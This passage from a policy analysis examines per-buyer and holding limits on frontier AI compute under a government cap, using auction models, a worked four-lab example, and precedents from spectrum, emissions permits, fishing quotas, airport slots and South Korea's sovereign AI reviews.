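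### When an open auction does well

McAfee's *Four Issues in Auctions and Market Design* (1999) reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that small companies tend to win auctions for capacity. According to Eső and colleagues, this result applies to one additional unit of capacity when at least two large companies already have more than they need. They show that it doesn't hold when companies compete for all the capacity at once. A government that sold a little extra compute each year would be closer to McAfee's case, while one that auctioned the whole supply under a new cap would be closer to the case Eső and colleagues studied.

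*When do auctions ensure the welfare-maximizing allocation of scarce inputs?* (Mayo and Sappington, 2016) also studies small additions. It separates a bidder's use value, which is what it gains by using the input, from its foreclosure value, which is what it gains by keeping the input from a rival. If more chips would help a small developer a lot, that developer bids high, but its larger rival also bids high to stop it. The two effects cancel out, and the already stronger company wins. Mayo and Sappington find that this is often the best result for society. The auction can pick the wrong winner when the weaker company is only moderately behind and the input would quickly make it more competitive. This finding would therefore support helping a capable second-tier lab more readily than imposing a general limit.

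*Allocating essential inputs* (Rey and Salant, 2024) makes a stronger case for a limit. It models an established company and a challenger that compete on price. The company with more of the input has lower costs and takes the whole market. The established company wins all of the input in every standard auction the paper examines. If the regulator sells the input in a series of small lots, the established company may even get them for nothing, because the challenger won't pay for a lot that isn't enough for it to catch up.

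*Making Auctions for Transport Capacity to Roll*, on rights to run trains, describes the reverse. In its model, a single large sale lets an established company block entry, while a series of sales may lead it to accept a competitor. Companies in the model share the market instead of one taking all of it. Selling in stages is therefore not a reliable substitute for a per-buyer limit.

Rey and Salant find that if the regulator cares mainly about customers, it should bring the two companies' costs as close together as possible. The same holds if it also values auction revenue, as long as it values a dollar of revenue at no more than 50 cents of benefit to customers. If it values revenue much more highly, it should leave one company with an advantage, because equal competitors earn little and can't pay much for the input. When the companies' costs are secret, the best division of the input in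 Rey and Salant's model doesn't depend on the bids.

### The four-lab auction with a 40% limit

In the four-lab auction described earlier, A and B took all 100 units at a price of 7. A had bid for 60 units at 10 each, B for 40 at 8, C for 20 at 7 and D for 10 at 5.

If no lab may buy more than 40 units, A and B get 40 each and C gets 20. The highest losing bid is now D's, so the price falls to 5 and revenue falls from 700 to 500. The total value the labs place on the compute falls from 920 to 860, because 20 units go to C, which values them at 7 each, instead of A, which values them at 10 each.

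Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squares of the companies' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000. The limit reduces the index from 60² + 40² = 5,200 to 40² + 40² + 20² = 3,600, which is like going from about 1.9 equal-sized buyers to 2.8.

All three winners are better off than under honest bidding without a limit, and only the public is worse off. B's gain rises from 40 to 120 and C's from zero to 40. A's gain rises from 180 to 200, because the lower price more than makes up for the units it loses.

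A could still gain a little more, 210, by asking for only 30 units, as it could without a limit. But the limit lowers the reserve price needed to make honest bidding best for both A and B from above 5.5 to just above 4.

The loss of 60 in value assumes that A's bid reflects only what A can do with the compute. Suppose instead that, for each of the last 20 units, 4 of A's 10 is foreclosure value, meaning what A gains by keeping the unit from C. The unit's use value to A would then be 6, which is less than C's 7, and the limit would increase the useful value of the compute by 20. The limit does better than an auction without one if more than 3 of A's 10 is foreclosure value. The regulator can't see foreclosure value in the bids, so it would have to look for other evidence, such as whether A already has idle chips.

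These figures also leave out the lower prices that customers may pay when three labs compete, the harm a careless lab could do to others, and whatever the government would have done with the lost 200. The Herfindahl index covers only this sale. If C already owned a million chips, giving it 20 more units would hardly spread compute more widely.

### Limits, reserved shares and discounts

A purchase limit caps how much a buyer can get in one sale, while a holding limit caps how much it can have at one time. The difference matters when companies start with unequal amounts of compute. Suppose an established lab holds 50 units, a challenger holds 20, and the government is selling 40 more. A purchase limit of 20 each would leave them with 70 and 40, so the gap would remain 30. Rey and Salant's formula for an equalising holding limit is half of the two companies' combined total after the sale, or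 (50 + 20 + 40)/2 = 55. The established lab could then add only 5 units, and the challenger could add 35.

A purchase limit can also fail after the sale. In the four-lab auction, C could sell its 20 units to A for between 7 and 10 each after paying 5. A would end up with 60 units again, and the public would have given up 200 in revenue for no lasting effect. A holding limit prevents this because it also applies to resale. Jehiel and Moldovanu argue more generally that a good initial allocation with restrictions on resale may be better than free trade afterwards.

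A set-aside reserves part of the supply for certain buyers, such as new or small developers, and a bidding discount lets them pay less than other buyers. The table compares these tools in the four-lab auction, assuming honest bids. In the third column, the regulator reserves 20 units for C and D, and in the last, it gives them a 20% discount.

| | No limit | 40% purchase limit | 20 units set aside | 20% discount |
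|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units for A, B, C and D | 60, 40, 0, 0 | 40, 40, 20, 0 | 60, 20, 20, 0 | 60, 20, 20, 0 |
| Price per unit | 7 | 5 | 8 (reserved units: 5) | 8 (C pays 6.40) |
| Value to the labs | 920 | 860 | 900 | 900 |
| Revenue | 700 | 500 | 740 | 768 |
| Herfindahl index | 5,200 | 3,600 | 4,400 | 4,400 |

The set-aside and the discount look better for public finances, and they help newcomers such as C. But the compute comes from B, while A, the largest buyer, still gets 60 units. A larger discount for C wouldn't change that, because B is the lowest winning bidder and loses its compute first.

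The revenue from the set-aside is also fragile, because only A and B compete for the other 80 units. If A asks for 40 units instead of 60, A and B can each get 40 at the reserve price of 3. A's gain then rises from 120 to 280, and revenue drops to 340.

Rey and Salant show that a set-aside can also be too large. If the government reserved 35 of the 40 new units for the challenger that started with 20, the challenger would have 55 and the established lab 50. In their model, the company with more units always wins the remaining ones, so the challenger would also take the last 5 and replace the established lab as the dominant company.

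### Choosing the percentage

A limit of 40% guarantees at least three holders if the whole supply sells, because two can take at most 80%. To guarantee at least n holders, the limit must be below 1/(n − 1), or below a half for three holders and below a third for four. But a tight limit can leave compute unsold. The next table shows several purchase limits in the four-lab auction, again with honest bids.

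| Limit | Units unsold | Value to the labs | Revenue | Herfindahl index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 920 | 700 | 5,200 |
| 50% | 0 | 890 | 700 | 4,200 |
| 40% | 0 | 860 | 500 | 3,600 |
| 35% | 0 | 820 | 300 | 2,950 |
| 25% | 20 | 640 | 240 | about 2,730 |

Revenue falls sharply once the limit is low enough that every buyer gets its full allowance, because no one then bids up the price. At 25%, the four labs together can use only 80 units. A regulator therefore needs to estimate the number of serious buyers before choosing a percentage, and to set a reserve price it can accept if few show up.

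The percentage also depends on what the total includes. By Epoch AI's median estimates, OpenAI was using about 11% of the AI compute running worldwide at the end of 2025, assuming that total was 16 million H100-equivalents. A limit of 40% of that total would have affected nobody. If the total included only the five developers in Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI's share would have been 28% and Google DeepMind's 26%. A 25% limit would have forced both to cut back, although Google DeepMind only slightly.

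The Herfindahl index for those five was about 2,200, lower than for any of the limits in the table, so frontier compute was not extremely concentrated among its users at that time. A limit would have served mainly to prevent the two-company dominance in Epoch AI's growth illustration.

### Room for a frontier training run

A developer may need a minimum amount of compute to do anything useful at the frontier. Suppose lab A needs all 60 units for a single training run. Under a 40% limit, A drops out. B, C and D get everything they ask for, 30 units go unsold, and the total value falls from 920 to 510.

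The smallest workable limit is easy to calculate. If a run takes R GPU-hours, the scheme covers N chips and the developer has H hours to finish, the limit must be at least

R / (N × H)

For a run of 350 million GPU-hours, the size of the largest known in mid-2026, a developer with 90 days, or 2,160 hours, would need the following share of the supply:

| Chips in the scheme (H100-equivalents) | Smallest limit that allows the run |
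|---|---|
| 16 million | 1% |
| 1 million | 16% |
| 300,000 | 54% |
| 100,000 | Impossible in 90 days |

With a million chips, a limit between 16% and 33% would allow a run of this size and guarantee at least four holders. With 300,000 chips, the regulator has to choose between allowing the run and guaranteeing at least three holders. A run ten times as large would need about 10% of a 16-million-chip supply, so a limit that is generous today could become too low if training runs grow faster than the cap. Developers also need chips to run experiments and serve customers during a training run.

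A small shared facility could limit each developer's GPU-hours per year instead of the number of chips it uses at one time. With 100,000 chips and an annual limit of 40%, a lab could use the whole facility for 146 days, just long enough for the 350-million-hour run, while everyone else waited. The facility could host at most two such runs a year, with about ten weeks left for other users, so its operator would need to decide whose run came first.

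### Sharing the money or sharing the compute

A government could let a few companies hold most of the compute while sharing the auction revenue with the public, as Plan A proposes. Growiec and colleagues treat that plan as equivalent to a tax on compute and robots that pays for a basic income. They find that it reduces income inequality but not inequality in ownership, because a narrow group still owns the compute. In the auction without a limit, the government could divide the 700 in revenue equally among all citizens, but A and B would still hold all 100 units and decide which models to train and which customers to serve.

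A per-buyer limit spreads control of compute among more companies, but it doesn't spread ownership among the public. If the same wealthy investors own companies A, B and C, moving 20 units of compute from A to C makes little difference to inequality. A limit addresses the power of individual companies, so a government also worried about inequality would need another policy, such as the shared ownership of capital that Growiec and colleagues favour.

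### Scale against several developers

The most obvious objection to a limit is that AI benefits from scale. Two labs with 40 units each may repeat the same experiments, while one with 80 could run them once and train a larger model. The economic models that favour equal shares mostly assume that each extra unit of capacity is less useful to a company than the last. But if a lab gets little from its chips until it has enough for a frontier run, splitting chips equally may waste them. This objection is strong for a facility of 100,000 chips but weak for a scheme of 16 million, where many developers could each have enough for such a run.

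Critics also fear that a limit would slow progress by holding back the most capable company. In his review of the evidence, Gilbert finds some support for this in process innovations, such as cheaper ways to make an existing product, because a larger producer saves more from each improvement. For new products, he finds little evidence that monopoly helps and some that competition does. One reason is that a monopolist's new product replaces its own existing sales, so the monopolist gains less from the invention than a newcomer would.

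Corrigan's *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (2025) describes an "inverted-U" relationship, in which some competition encourages innovation but too much reduces the profits that pay for research. AT&T's Bell Labs supports both sides. Profits from a telephone monopoly helped pay for the research behind the semiconductor and the laser, but AT&T also kept inventions such as the answering machine off the market because they might harm its business. In 1956 a legal settlement made AT&T license more than 7,800 patents, and follow-on innovation outside telecommunications rose by 15%. The settlement shared the laboratory's results but left the laboratory intact, unlike a remedy that divides up its equipment.

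People who welcome slower AI progress may still object that a per-buyer limit makes the race between developers more dangerous. A lab that is a year ahead can spend six months on safety tests and still be first, which it couldn't do if it were level with two others. In some of the patent-race models in Gilbert's survey, companies compete hardest when they are close together and a company that falls far behind gives up, which supports this concern. In others, a follower works harder to catch up and the leader relaxes. Models of this kind can't establish whether a leading AI lab would use its lead for safety.

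Having only one or two developers also has dangers. Corrigan warns of a "digital monoculture" in which a few companies build nearly identical systems with the same weaknesses. The Open Markets Institute, an American group that campaigns against monopoly, adds in its *Submission to the Office of Science and Technology Policy's Request for Information* (2025) that public services could come to depend on a handful of companies, which could cut off users they disliked. A government may also find it harder to order a pause, or to punish a company for unsafe work, when it has no other supplier to turn to.

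How much a per-buyer limit would intensify the race between developers depends on how many capable developers there would be without it. At the end of 2025, at least five companies had more than enough chips for a training run as large as the largest known. Limiting each company to 20–30% of their combined compute would mainly keep the number of such companies from falling from five to two, whereas a set-aside large enough for a sixth company to train a frontier model would add a competitor. A total cap also prevents developers from racing by building more data centres, although they could still test their models less thoroughly. A government that already has a cap and worries about both racing and concentrated power can therefore defend a limit on the largest holders more easily than special help for new frontier developers.

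## What per-buyer limits have done in spectrum, emissions and fishing

No government has yet limited how much frontier compute one company may hold. But regulators have for decades limited the radio spectrum, emission permits and fishing quota that a company can buy or own. These markets differ from compute in important ways, but they show what such limits have done in practice, while most of the case for a compute limit rests on economic models.

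### Mobile licences in the United States

Mobile networks carry their signals on radio spectrum, a range of frequencies that governments license in blocks measured in megahertz (MHz). Before the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) began selling licences for a new generation of mobile services in 1994, it limited each company to 45 MHz in any one area. *Using Spectrum Auctions to Enhance Competition in Wireless Services* (Cramton, Kwerel and colleagues, 2011) explains that the established operators already had 25 MHz in their home areas. Adding one of the large new 30 MHz blocks would have put them 10 MHz over the limit, so they could buy those blocks only in other areas.

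The FCC's per-buyer limit on spectrum left room for new networks. A group led by Sprint, then mainly a long-distance telephone company, won licences covering much of the country, and Sprint remained a national mobile operator until T-Mobile bought it in 2020. The FCC replaced the fixed limit with case-by-case reviews in 2003. By the end of 2005, mergers had cut the number of national operators from six to four. The limit had probably held back some of those mergers, although the cost of building new networks also gave companies a reason to merge.

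The FCC also tried a set-aside, reserving a block of spectrum for businesses with less than $125 million in annual revenue and less than $500 million in assets. Winners paid 10% at first and the rest over ten years, so small companies could bid billions of dollars they didn't have. The three largest bidders went bankrupt, and the fourth missed its down payment. Together they had made about three-quarters of the $10 billion in winning bids.

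The largest of them, NextWave, had bid $4.2 billion. The FCC cancelled its licences and resold them, but in 2003 the Supreme Court ruled that the FCC couldn't revoke a company's licences for missed payments while the company was in bankruptcy proceedings. NextWave returned three-quarters of the licences in a settlement and sold the rest for $3 billion to Verizon, one of the largest operators in the country. Most of the reserved spectrum brought the public no benefit for almost ten years.

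The loans caused much of this damage. A bidder who promised $1 billion risked only $100 million at first, and could keep the licence if prices rose or default if they fell. Requiring full payment in advance would have prevented that, but it would not have prevented the sale to Verizon.

Discounts for small businesses did little harm or good. In one auction, small companies with a 25% discount bid against each other until their net prices were slightly higher than those of similar licences sold without a discount. Some small bidders had backing from large telecoms companies, and critics called them fronts. Cramton and colleagues conclude that the discounts had no major effect on competition between mobile operators.

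### New operators in Europe and Canada

In 2000, the British government auctioned five licences for third-generation mobile services. It allowed each bidder only one and reserved one for a newcomer to the market, which already had four operators. Hutchison, a Hong Kong company, used the reserved licence to launch the network Three in 2003. Three competed with the older operators until it merged with Vodafone in 2025.

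Germany and Austria also limited what each bidder could win. In each country, six companies got licences but only four operators survived. Switzerland offered four licences when it already had four operators. Potential newcomers partnered with those operators before the bidding began, and the licences sold for very little.

Canada reserved three blocks of spectrum in 2008 for companies other than its three largest operators, and every part of the country got at least one new entrant. Two of those three operators later bought entrants, with Telus buying Public Mobile and Rogers buying Mobilicity. Another entrant, the Quebec cable company Vidéotron, survived and in 2023 took over Freedom Mobile, which had also begun as a new entrant.

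Sprint, Three and Vidéotron all had either a rich parent company or an existing business to build on. A newcomer that gets spectrum through a set-aside still needs the money and customers to run a network for years. Regulators can also undo a limit after the sale. The FCC allowed each bidder only one of the two satellite radio licences it sold, but later let the two winners merge.

Analysis Group, an economic consultancy, is much harsher, arguing that rules favouring some bidders over others haven't worked, have distorted prices and have delayed the use of new spectrum. NextWave fits that description well, but Three, which provided two decades of competition, doesn't.

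### The effect on prices and investment

Comparing countries with and without spectrum limits can mislead, because governments are most likely to adopt limits where they already worry about concentration. The best cross-country evidence is on the number of operators, which the limits are meant to protect. *Evaluating Market Consolidation in Mobile Communications* (Genakos, Valletti and Verboven, 2018) covers 33 rich countries from 2002 to 2014. It estimates that going from four equal-sized operators to three would raise customers' bills by about 16% and each operator's investment by about 19%. The effect on total investment was unclear.

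Keeping a fourth competitor therefore seems to lower prices but also reduce each company's investment. This trade-off is probably good for mobile users, but less clearly so for AI, where one developer has to pay for a frontier training run alone.

Cramton and colleagues think that releasing more spectrum matters more than any of these rules, and cite cross-country research by Hazlett and Munoz (2009) that links more spectrum to lower prices and stronger competition. A government that caps total compute to slow AI development can't increase supply in the same way, so it has to rely more on per-buyer limits.

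### How far spectrum resembles compute

In both markets, a few large companies do most of the buying, and a newcomer needs much else besides the scarce input to compete. Established companies also have a reason to pay extra to keep newcomers out. In a model that Cramton and colleagues use, the more licences these companies already hold, the more they will pay.

But compute reserved for a developer that can't use it would lose its value much faster than unused spectrum. NextWave's licences were still worth billions after years of litigation, whereas AI chips left idle for that long would be nearly worthless.

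The supply of spectrum also grows slowly. By contrast, if total AI compute grows 2.6-fold in a year, a company that starts with 10% of it and buys no more will end the year with less than 4%. Each year's new chips give newcomers another chance, but a large company can take over the market within a few years by buying most of them. A limit set once and reviewed a decade later would therefore suit spectrum better than compute.

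### Limits on emission permits

The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI) caps carbon dioxide from power plants in eleven eastern American states. Power companies need a permit, called an allowance, for every short ton they emit, and they can save unused allowances for later years. Nearly all allowances enter the market through quarterly uniform-price auctions.

RGGI, Inc.'s *Auction Notice for CO2 Allowance Auction 73* (2026) bars anyone from bidding for more than 25% of the initial offering. Companies share one limit if, for example, one owns more than 20% of another's shares or they have agreed to bid together.

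California's programme, which holds joint auctions with Quebec, covers industry and fuels as well as electricity. The California Air Resources Board (CARB) also sets a purchase limit of 25% for companies that must cover their emissions, and a limit of 4% for voluntary participants, such as investment firms. The quantities below come from RGGI's notice for September 2026 and CARB's *Auction Notice* (2026) for August.

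| | RGGI | California: companies with emissions to cover | California: voluntary participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase limit per auction | 25% | 25% | 4% |
| Allowances on sale | 27.4 million | 49.0 million | 49.0 million |
| Most one buyer could get | 6.8 million | 12.3 million | 2.0 million |
| Holding limit in 2026 | None | 9.45 million, plus an exemption | 9.45 million |

California's holding limit for current allowances follows a formula:

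H = 2.5 + 0.025 × (B − 25)

H is the most that one company and its affiliates can hold, and B is the total number of allowances that California and Quebec issue for the year, both in millions. The 2026 budget is 303.08 million, so the limit is 9.45 million. A big oil refiner may need more than that to cover its own emissions, so CARB exempts a further amount, based on the company's reported emissions, if the company moves those allowances into an account it can't sell them from.

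This is a working example of a declining ceiling. When CARB proposed tighter budgets in January 2026, its staff calculated that the holding limit would fall to 6.95 million allowances by 2030. They expected companies near the limit to sell some of their holdings, bringing 22 million allowances a year onto the market, compared with 14 million under the old budgets. CARB has since adopted the amendments. ICAP, a forum for governments with carbon markets, reported that they would take effect on 1 September.

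The ceiling falls more slowly than the total, however, so it rises as a share of the year's allowances, from 3.1% in 2026 to 3.4% in 2030. A regulator that wanted to reduce companies' shares of compute would have to set its schedule of limits in percentages. In a market that grows 2.6-fold a year, a constant limit of 3% would let a company's holding grow 2.6-fold a year too.

### How one large holder can move the price

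These limits are meant to stop a company from controlling the price of permits. Hahn (1984), in *Market Power and Transferable Property Rights*, modelled a market with one large company that can affect the price and many small ones that can't. The large company keeps the price down by buying too few permits if it needs more, or keeps the price up by selling too few if it has some to spare.

Suppose there are 100 permits. Each further permit is worth 12 minus a tenth of the number already held, both to the large company and to the small companies as a group. The total value is highest if each side has 50, which makes the price 7. The table shows what the large company does if the government gives it some permits free and the small companies get the rest.

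| Free permits for the large company | What it does | Permits it ends up with | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Buys 20 | 40 | 6 |
| 50 | Nothing | 50 | 7 |
| 80 | Sells 20 | 60 | 8 |

In the first row, the company could buy 30 permits at 7 for 210. By buying only 20, it lowers the price to 6 and pays 120. It saves 90, and the ten permits it gives up are worth 75 to it, so it gains 15. In the last row, it could sell 30 permits at 7 and earn 210. By selling only 20, it raises the price to 8 and earns 160, but the ten it keeps are worth 65 to it, so it again gains 15. Both times, ten permits end up with the side that values them less, and the permits' total value falls by 10.

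Chavez and Stranlund (2003) summarise Hahn's general result that the market works at the lowest cost only if the large company starts with exactly the number of permits it will end up using, as in the middle row. A regulator would need to predict that number, which is hard to do for power plants and harder for AI companies whose needs quadruple in a year.

A holding limit of 50 would prevent the outcome in the last row, because the company could never have 80 permits to hold back. It wouldn't stop the company from gaining by buying less, as it does in the first row. Lab A used the same tactic, demand reduction, in the four-lab auction, and a higher reserve price is a better remedy for it.

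### What the market monitors found

RGGI pays an outside firm, Potomac Economics, to look for such behaviour. The firm's *Annual Report on the Market for RGGI CO2 Allowances* (2025) found no evidence of anti-competitive conduct in a year when an average of 50 companies bid in each auction. Its *Market Monitor Report for Auction 72* (2026) found no material evidence of collusion or manipulation in the June 2026 auction, which had 55 bidders.

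The purchase limit may only partly explain why the market was competitive. The three companies that needed the most allowances accounted for 39% of expected demand, and many others bid against them, so the market might have been competitive anyway.

The limit also didn't prevent one company from holding a large share. At the end of 2025, the ten largest investors held 23% of all allowances, and nearly all of that belonged to a single company. It had somewhat less than 40 million of the 175 million allowances in circulation, while the whole market had a surplus of 48 million beyond what companies needed for emissions up to then. The company may have needed some of its allowances for its own power plants.

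A purchase limit still lets a company build up a large holding, because the limit resets at every auction and doesn't cover allowances bought from other companies. The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI) has no holding limit, so its market monitor has to judge whether each large holding has a legitimate purpose. The monitor also argues that a big surplus makes hoarding harder, since a hoarder would have to buy more allowances.

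California is trying to stop companies from avoiding its limits by acting together. Under the proposal, companies would have to share one limit if the same person knew their market positions or the same registered trading adviser worked for them, with some exceptions for consultants. CARB's staff estimated that this would bring another 23 million allowances onto the market, mostly from voluntary participants. Staff first proposed giving affected companies until the end of 2029 to divide up their shared limits, but CARB later moved the deadline to 2027, cCarbon reported. CCCA (2026) objected in comments to CARB that there was no evidence of a coordination problem.

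### How far emission permits resemble compute

Emission markets come closest to a compute cap in legal design, since both have a government-set total, regular auctions and identical permits. Unlike compute, however, emission permits can be saved and used later in a shortage. RGGI's September 2026 auction included allowances from 2012, which power companies could still use at full value.

GPU-hours can't be saved for later use. If a company withheld a third of this month's hours, its rivals would have no reserve to fall back on, but the company would have to pay again every month to maintain the shortage. A hoarder would do better to buy permits to install chips, if the scheme let companies save them. A compute regulator should therefore make permits expire early, or at least count saved permits towards the holding limit.

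Compute also has far fewer large buyers. A 25% limit doesn't restrict most of RGGI's bidders, but among the five largest AI developers it would have restricted both OpenAI and Google DeepMind at the end of 2025. The monitors' good results come from a market in which the limit rarely mattered, so those results provide little evidence about a limit that restricts the two biggest companies from the start.

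### Ownership limits in fishing

An individual fishing quota gives its holder a percentage of each year's permitted catch. Alaska introduced these quotas for halibut in 1995. Before then, anyone with a boat could fish until the fleet had caught the permitted total, and the season in the main areas had shrunk to a few days a year. Under the quotas, the season lasts about eight months.

The designers wanted to keep a fleet of small, locally owned boats, so they set very low limits. One person or company can generally hold no more than 0.5% of the halibut quota across south-east Alaska and the Gulf of Alaska. Other rules limit each boat's catch and tie most quota to boats of a certain size. Many of the smallest holdings are in blocks that owners can't divide, and each person can hold only a few blocks.

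The fleet still shrank, from more than 3,000 boats to about 1,000. About 4,800 people and companies received halibut quota at the start, and two decades later roughly half as many held it. Much of this reduction was useful, since many boats had been needed only for the race to catch fish in a few days. The rules did prevent a handful of companies from buying the whole fishery, but a 0.5% limit guarantees only 200 holders, so thousands could sell their quota without anyone breaking it.

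New Zealand, which introduced quotas in 1986, had different aims and much looser limits. Its Fisheries Act of 1996 lets one owner and its associates hold up to 35% of the quota for most species and 45% for several deep-water ones. The limit for rock lobster is 10% in any one area. The minister can approve larger holdings. Under a 35% limit, as few as three owners can hold all the quota for a species, and a small group of large companies came to own most of the country's quota.

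### When owners lease out their quota

Limits on quota ownership don't determine who does the fishing. Since 2001, quota owners in New Zealand have received a separate right to each year's catch, which they can sell while keeping the quota. The ownership limit doesn't apply to these annual rights, so a company with 35% of the quota could buy rights to another 20% of the year's catch and control 55% of it. Large owners also supply annual rights to independent skippers on condition that the skippers sell them the fish, which gives the owners considerable control over boats they don't own.

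Fishing on leased quota can become the norm. *The Elephant in the Room* (Pinkerton and Edwards, 2009) reports that the leased share of British Columbia's halibut quota rose from 19% in 1993 to 79% in 2006.

Alaska tried to prevent this by banning most leases and requiring owners to be on board when their quota was fished. Owners who had received quota at the start were allowed to hire a skipper instead. Some used this exemption to buy more quota and stay ashore while hired skippers fished it. In 2014, regulators banned them from using hired skippers for most quota acquired after February 2010. The practice had been legal for 15 years by that cutoff date.

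### How far fishing resembles compute

A fishing quota is a share of a total that changes every year, and a compute quota might work the same way. But the total catch doesn't multiply as the supply of compute can. The Alaskan halibut catch limit fell by more than half between the early 2000s and the mid-2010s, so fishers had to buy quota from each other to land as much as before. When compute grows, a regulator can make room for newcomers by giving them a larger share of the new supply, without forcing existing holders to sell.

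Fishers also gain little by driving out a competitor, because they sell into a large market where one boat hardly affects the price. Consolidation in fishing came mostly from lower costs and owners' retirement. AI developers have an additional reason to buy, which is to keep compute from their competitors. A halibut fisher can also make a living from a fraction of 1% of the catch, but a limit as low as Alaska's would rule out a frontier training run in all but the largest compute schemes.

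The experience with leasing fishing quota applies more directly, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, as many fishers in British Columbia rent their quota. A compute limit therefore has to count rented chips, and exempting existing rental contracts could cause the same trouble as Alaska's exemption for its first quota holders.

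## Setting how long a quota lasts, how it is renewed and how it shrinks

Alaska's fishers could keep their halibut quota until they chose to sell it. A government that caps compute could let companies keep their quotas on the same terms, or it could set an end date, make renewal depend on performance, or take back part of every quota each year. Aviation regulators have long used some of these rules, and South Korea repeatedly reviews the AI developers it supplies with chips.

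### Security for investors and room for newcomers

A company that is sure of keeping its quota has good reason to build data centres and write software for them. Suppose a data centre costs $6 billion and earns $1 billion a year for ten years, but only while its owner has a quota. If the quota lasts three years and the owner has an even chance of keeping it each time it expires, expected earnings are about $5.4 billion, so the company won't build. Five-year terms with the same odds raise expected earnings to $7.5 billion, which is enough to justify building. The example exaggerates the danger a little, because an owner that lost its quota could rent the building to the next holder, although software written for one lab's models would be harder to pass on.

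A long-lasting quota, on the other hand, leaves compute with whoever was strongest when the government sold it. Someone who would make better use of the compute could offer to buy the quota, but *Depreciating Licenses* (Weyl and Zhang, 2021) explains why such deals often fail. The holder doesn't know how much the buyer would pay, so it asks for more than the quota is worth to itself and sometimes loses a sale that would have helped both. Many winners of the American spectrum lotteries kept their licences for years without using them. An AI developer also has another reason to refuse, because the most likely buyer is a competitor.

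A one-off sale of permanent quotas gives companies the most security, but the government has only one chance to allocate them well. A fixed term guarantees another chance, although holders invest less as the end approaches. Milgrom, Weyl and Zhang (2017), in *Redesigning Spectrum Licenses*, call a licence with little time left a "lame duck". American mobile licences have usually lasted 10 or 15 years, but holders expected to renew them, which made them nearly permanent. When the FCC proposed three-year licences for one band, industry groups objected that three years was too short to recover the cost of some networks.

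If all quotas last five years and expire together, a newcomer that arrives a year after the sale must wait four years for the next one, and an established lab can lose its whole quota in a single auction. Staggered expiry avoids both problems. If a fifth of the quotas expire each year, a lab with 40 of 100 units competes for only 8 of them each year, and newcomers can bid every year. But only 20 units are on sale each year, so a newcomer that needs 60 for a training run would have to win every unit for three years.

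### Use it or lose it

A regulator can also let companies keep their quotas for as long as they use them. European airports apply this rule to slots, which are rights to take off or land at a set time. An airline must use a slot at least eight times out of ten over a six-month season or risk losing it to a competitor (Hetzner, 2022, *Airlines square off with the EU and one another*).

Passenger numbers collapsed during the pandemic, but airlines still wanted to keep their slots. The National's *Ghost flights* (January 2022) reported that Lufthansa said it would have to run 18,000 empty flights that winter, while its subsidiary Brussels Airlines expected to run 3,000 by the end of March. The European Commission had already relaxed the rule and offered exemptions for justified non-use. A Commission spokesman said in DW's *EU airlines seek relief to avoid 'ghost flights'* that he had seen no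 evidence of airlines flying empty planes.

Later counts suggest that there were many such flights. *More than 10,000 'ghost flights' flew over European skies in winter 2021/22* (Barrell, 2023) takes the figure in its title from Greenpeace. It also cites a Guardian report that used British airport data to count 15,000 since March 2020. Neither count shows how many planes flew only to protect a slot, and Lufthansa had an interest in a high estimate because it wanted looser rules. But airlines have a clear incentive to make such flights, since a slot at a busy airport can be worth far more than the cost of some wasted flights.

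Faking the use of a chip is much cheaper than flying an empty plane to keep an airport slot. Suppose a lab has 100,000 H100s and permits to run them but useful work for only 60,000, and the regulator requires it to keep 80% of them busy. It can run meaningless jobs on 20,000 chips, which would use about $20 million of electricity a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. If permits rent for $2 per GPU-hour, the lab already gives up about $700 million a year by not renting out its 40,000 spare permits. Another $20 million wouldn't deter a lab willing to lose that much to keep compute from a rival. To enforce the rule properly, inspectors would have to judge whether each job was worth running.

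### New York's abandoned slot auctions

American regulators have tried to reopen airport slots that airlines had held for decades. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) limited flights at New York's LaGuardia Airport from 1969 and let airlines trade slots from 1985. The airlines that already had slots kept 95% of them. According to the FAA's *Congestion Management Rule for LaGuardia Airport* (2008), airlines then kept competitors out by trading privately, so outsiders often didn't know that slots were for sale. Some airlines complained that their competitors refused to sell. The 1985 rules also included a use-it-or-lose-it requirement, but neither that nor the right to trade had done much to open the airport.

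In 2006 the FAA proposed to limit how long slots at LaGuardia lasted, so that 10% of the airport's capacity would become available every year. After airlines and others commented, it adopted a weaker plan, under which airlines would keep about 85% of the slots free on ten-year leases. It would abolish another 5% to reduce delays, then take back about 10% over five years and auction them. The FAA estimated the auctions' net benefit at $65.4 million, according to GAO's *Department of Transportation, Federal Aviation Administration*, a summary by Congress's auditors.

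The same auditors had concluded that the FAA had no legal power to auction slots. Airlines argued that the slots belonged to them and that the government could not take them back when the leases ended. On 8 December 2008, the day before the rule was due to take effect, a federal appeals court suspended it (D.C. Circuit, *Order Granting Motions to Stay*, 2008). Congress then banned such auctions for the rest of the financial year. The FAA (2009) withdrew the rule in October 2009, citing this ban and the weak economy.

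The auctions never took place, and no court made a final ruling on whether they were legal. The episode therefore doesn't show how well they would have worked, but it does show how hard it is to shorten a right once companies rely on it. The FAA noted that airlines had treated slots as property for about 25 years, listing them as assets and borrowing against them. A compute regulator would have a much stronger case if the law clearly authorized it to take quotas back and the first quotas stated when and how they would shrink.

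### South Korea's review rounds

South Korea's sovereign AI project, launched in June 2025, supplies chips to selected teams so that they can build models at least 95% as good as the world's leading ones. Teams compete to keep the chips, and those that do poorly in a review lose them. The project doesn't cap compute, so a team that fails the review can still rent chips elsewhere.

In the first review, in January 2026, teams could earn up to 40 points for benchmark tests, 35 for expert assessments and 25 for users' opinions. The government had planned to keep four of the five original teams but kept only LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage. According to The Korea Herald's *LG, SKT, Upstage advance in Korea’s sovereign AI project*, Naver Cloud, an early favourite, lost its place because it had adapted foreign models instead of training its own from scratch.

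The government then announced an extra round to fill the fourth place. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea’s homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms* (2026) reported that Naver Cloud and the other eliminated team, NC AI, declined to try again. One industry insider said the announcement was abrupt and that many companies saw too little reward for the risk. Motif Technologies, a start-up, eventually took the place.

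Motif lost it again in the second review, on 18 August. Its model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used benchmark, while the three surviving teams' models scored 37, 35 and 31. But the science ministry judged Motif's model somewhat less usable, according to The Korea Times' *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (2026). The review scores were close. A different team led in each category, and the best and worst teams were 4 points apart on benchmarks, 2.4 on expert assessments and 5 on users' opinions.

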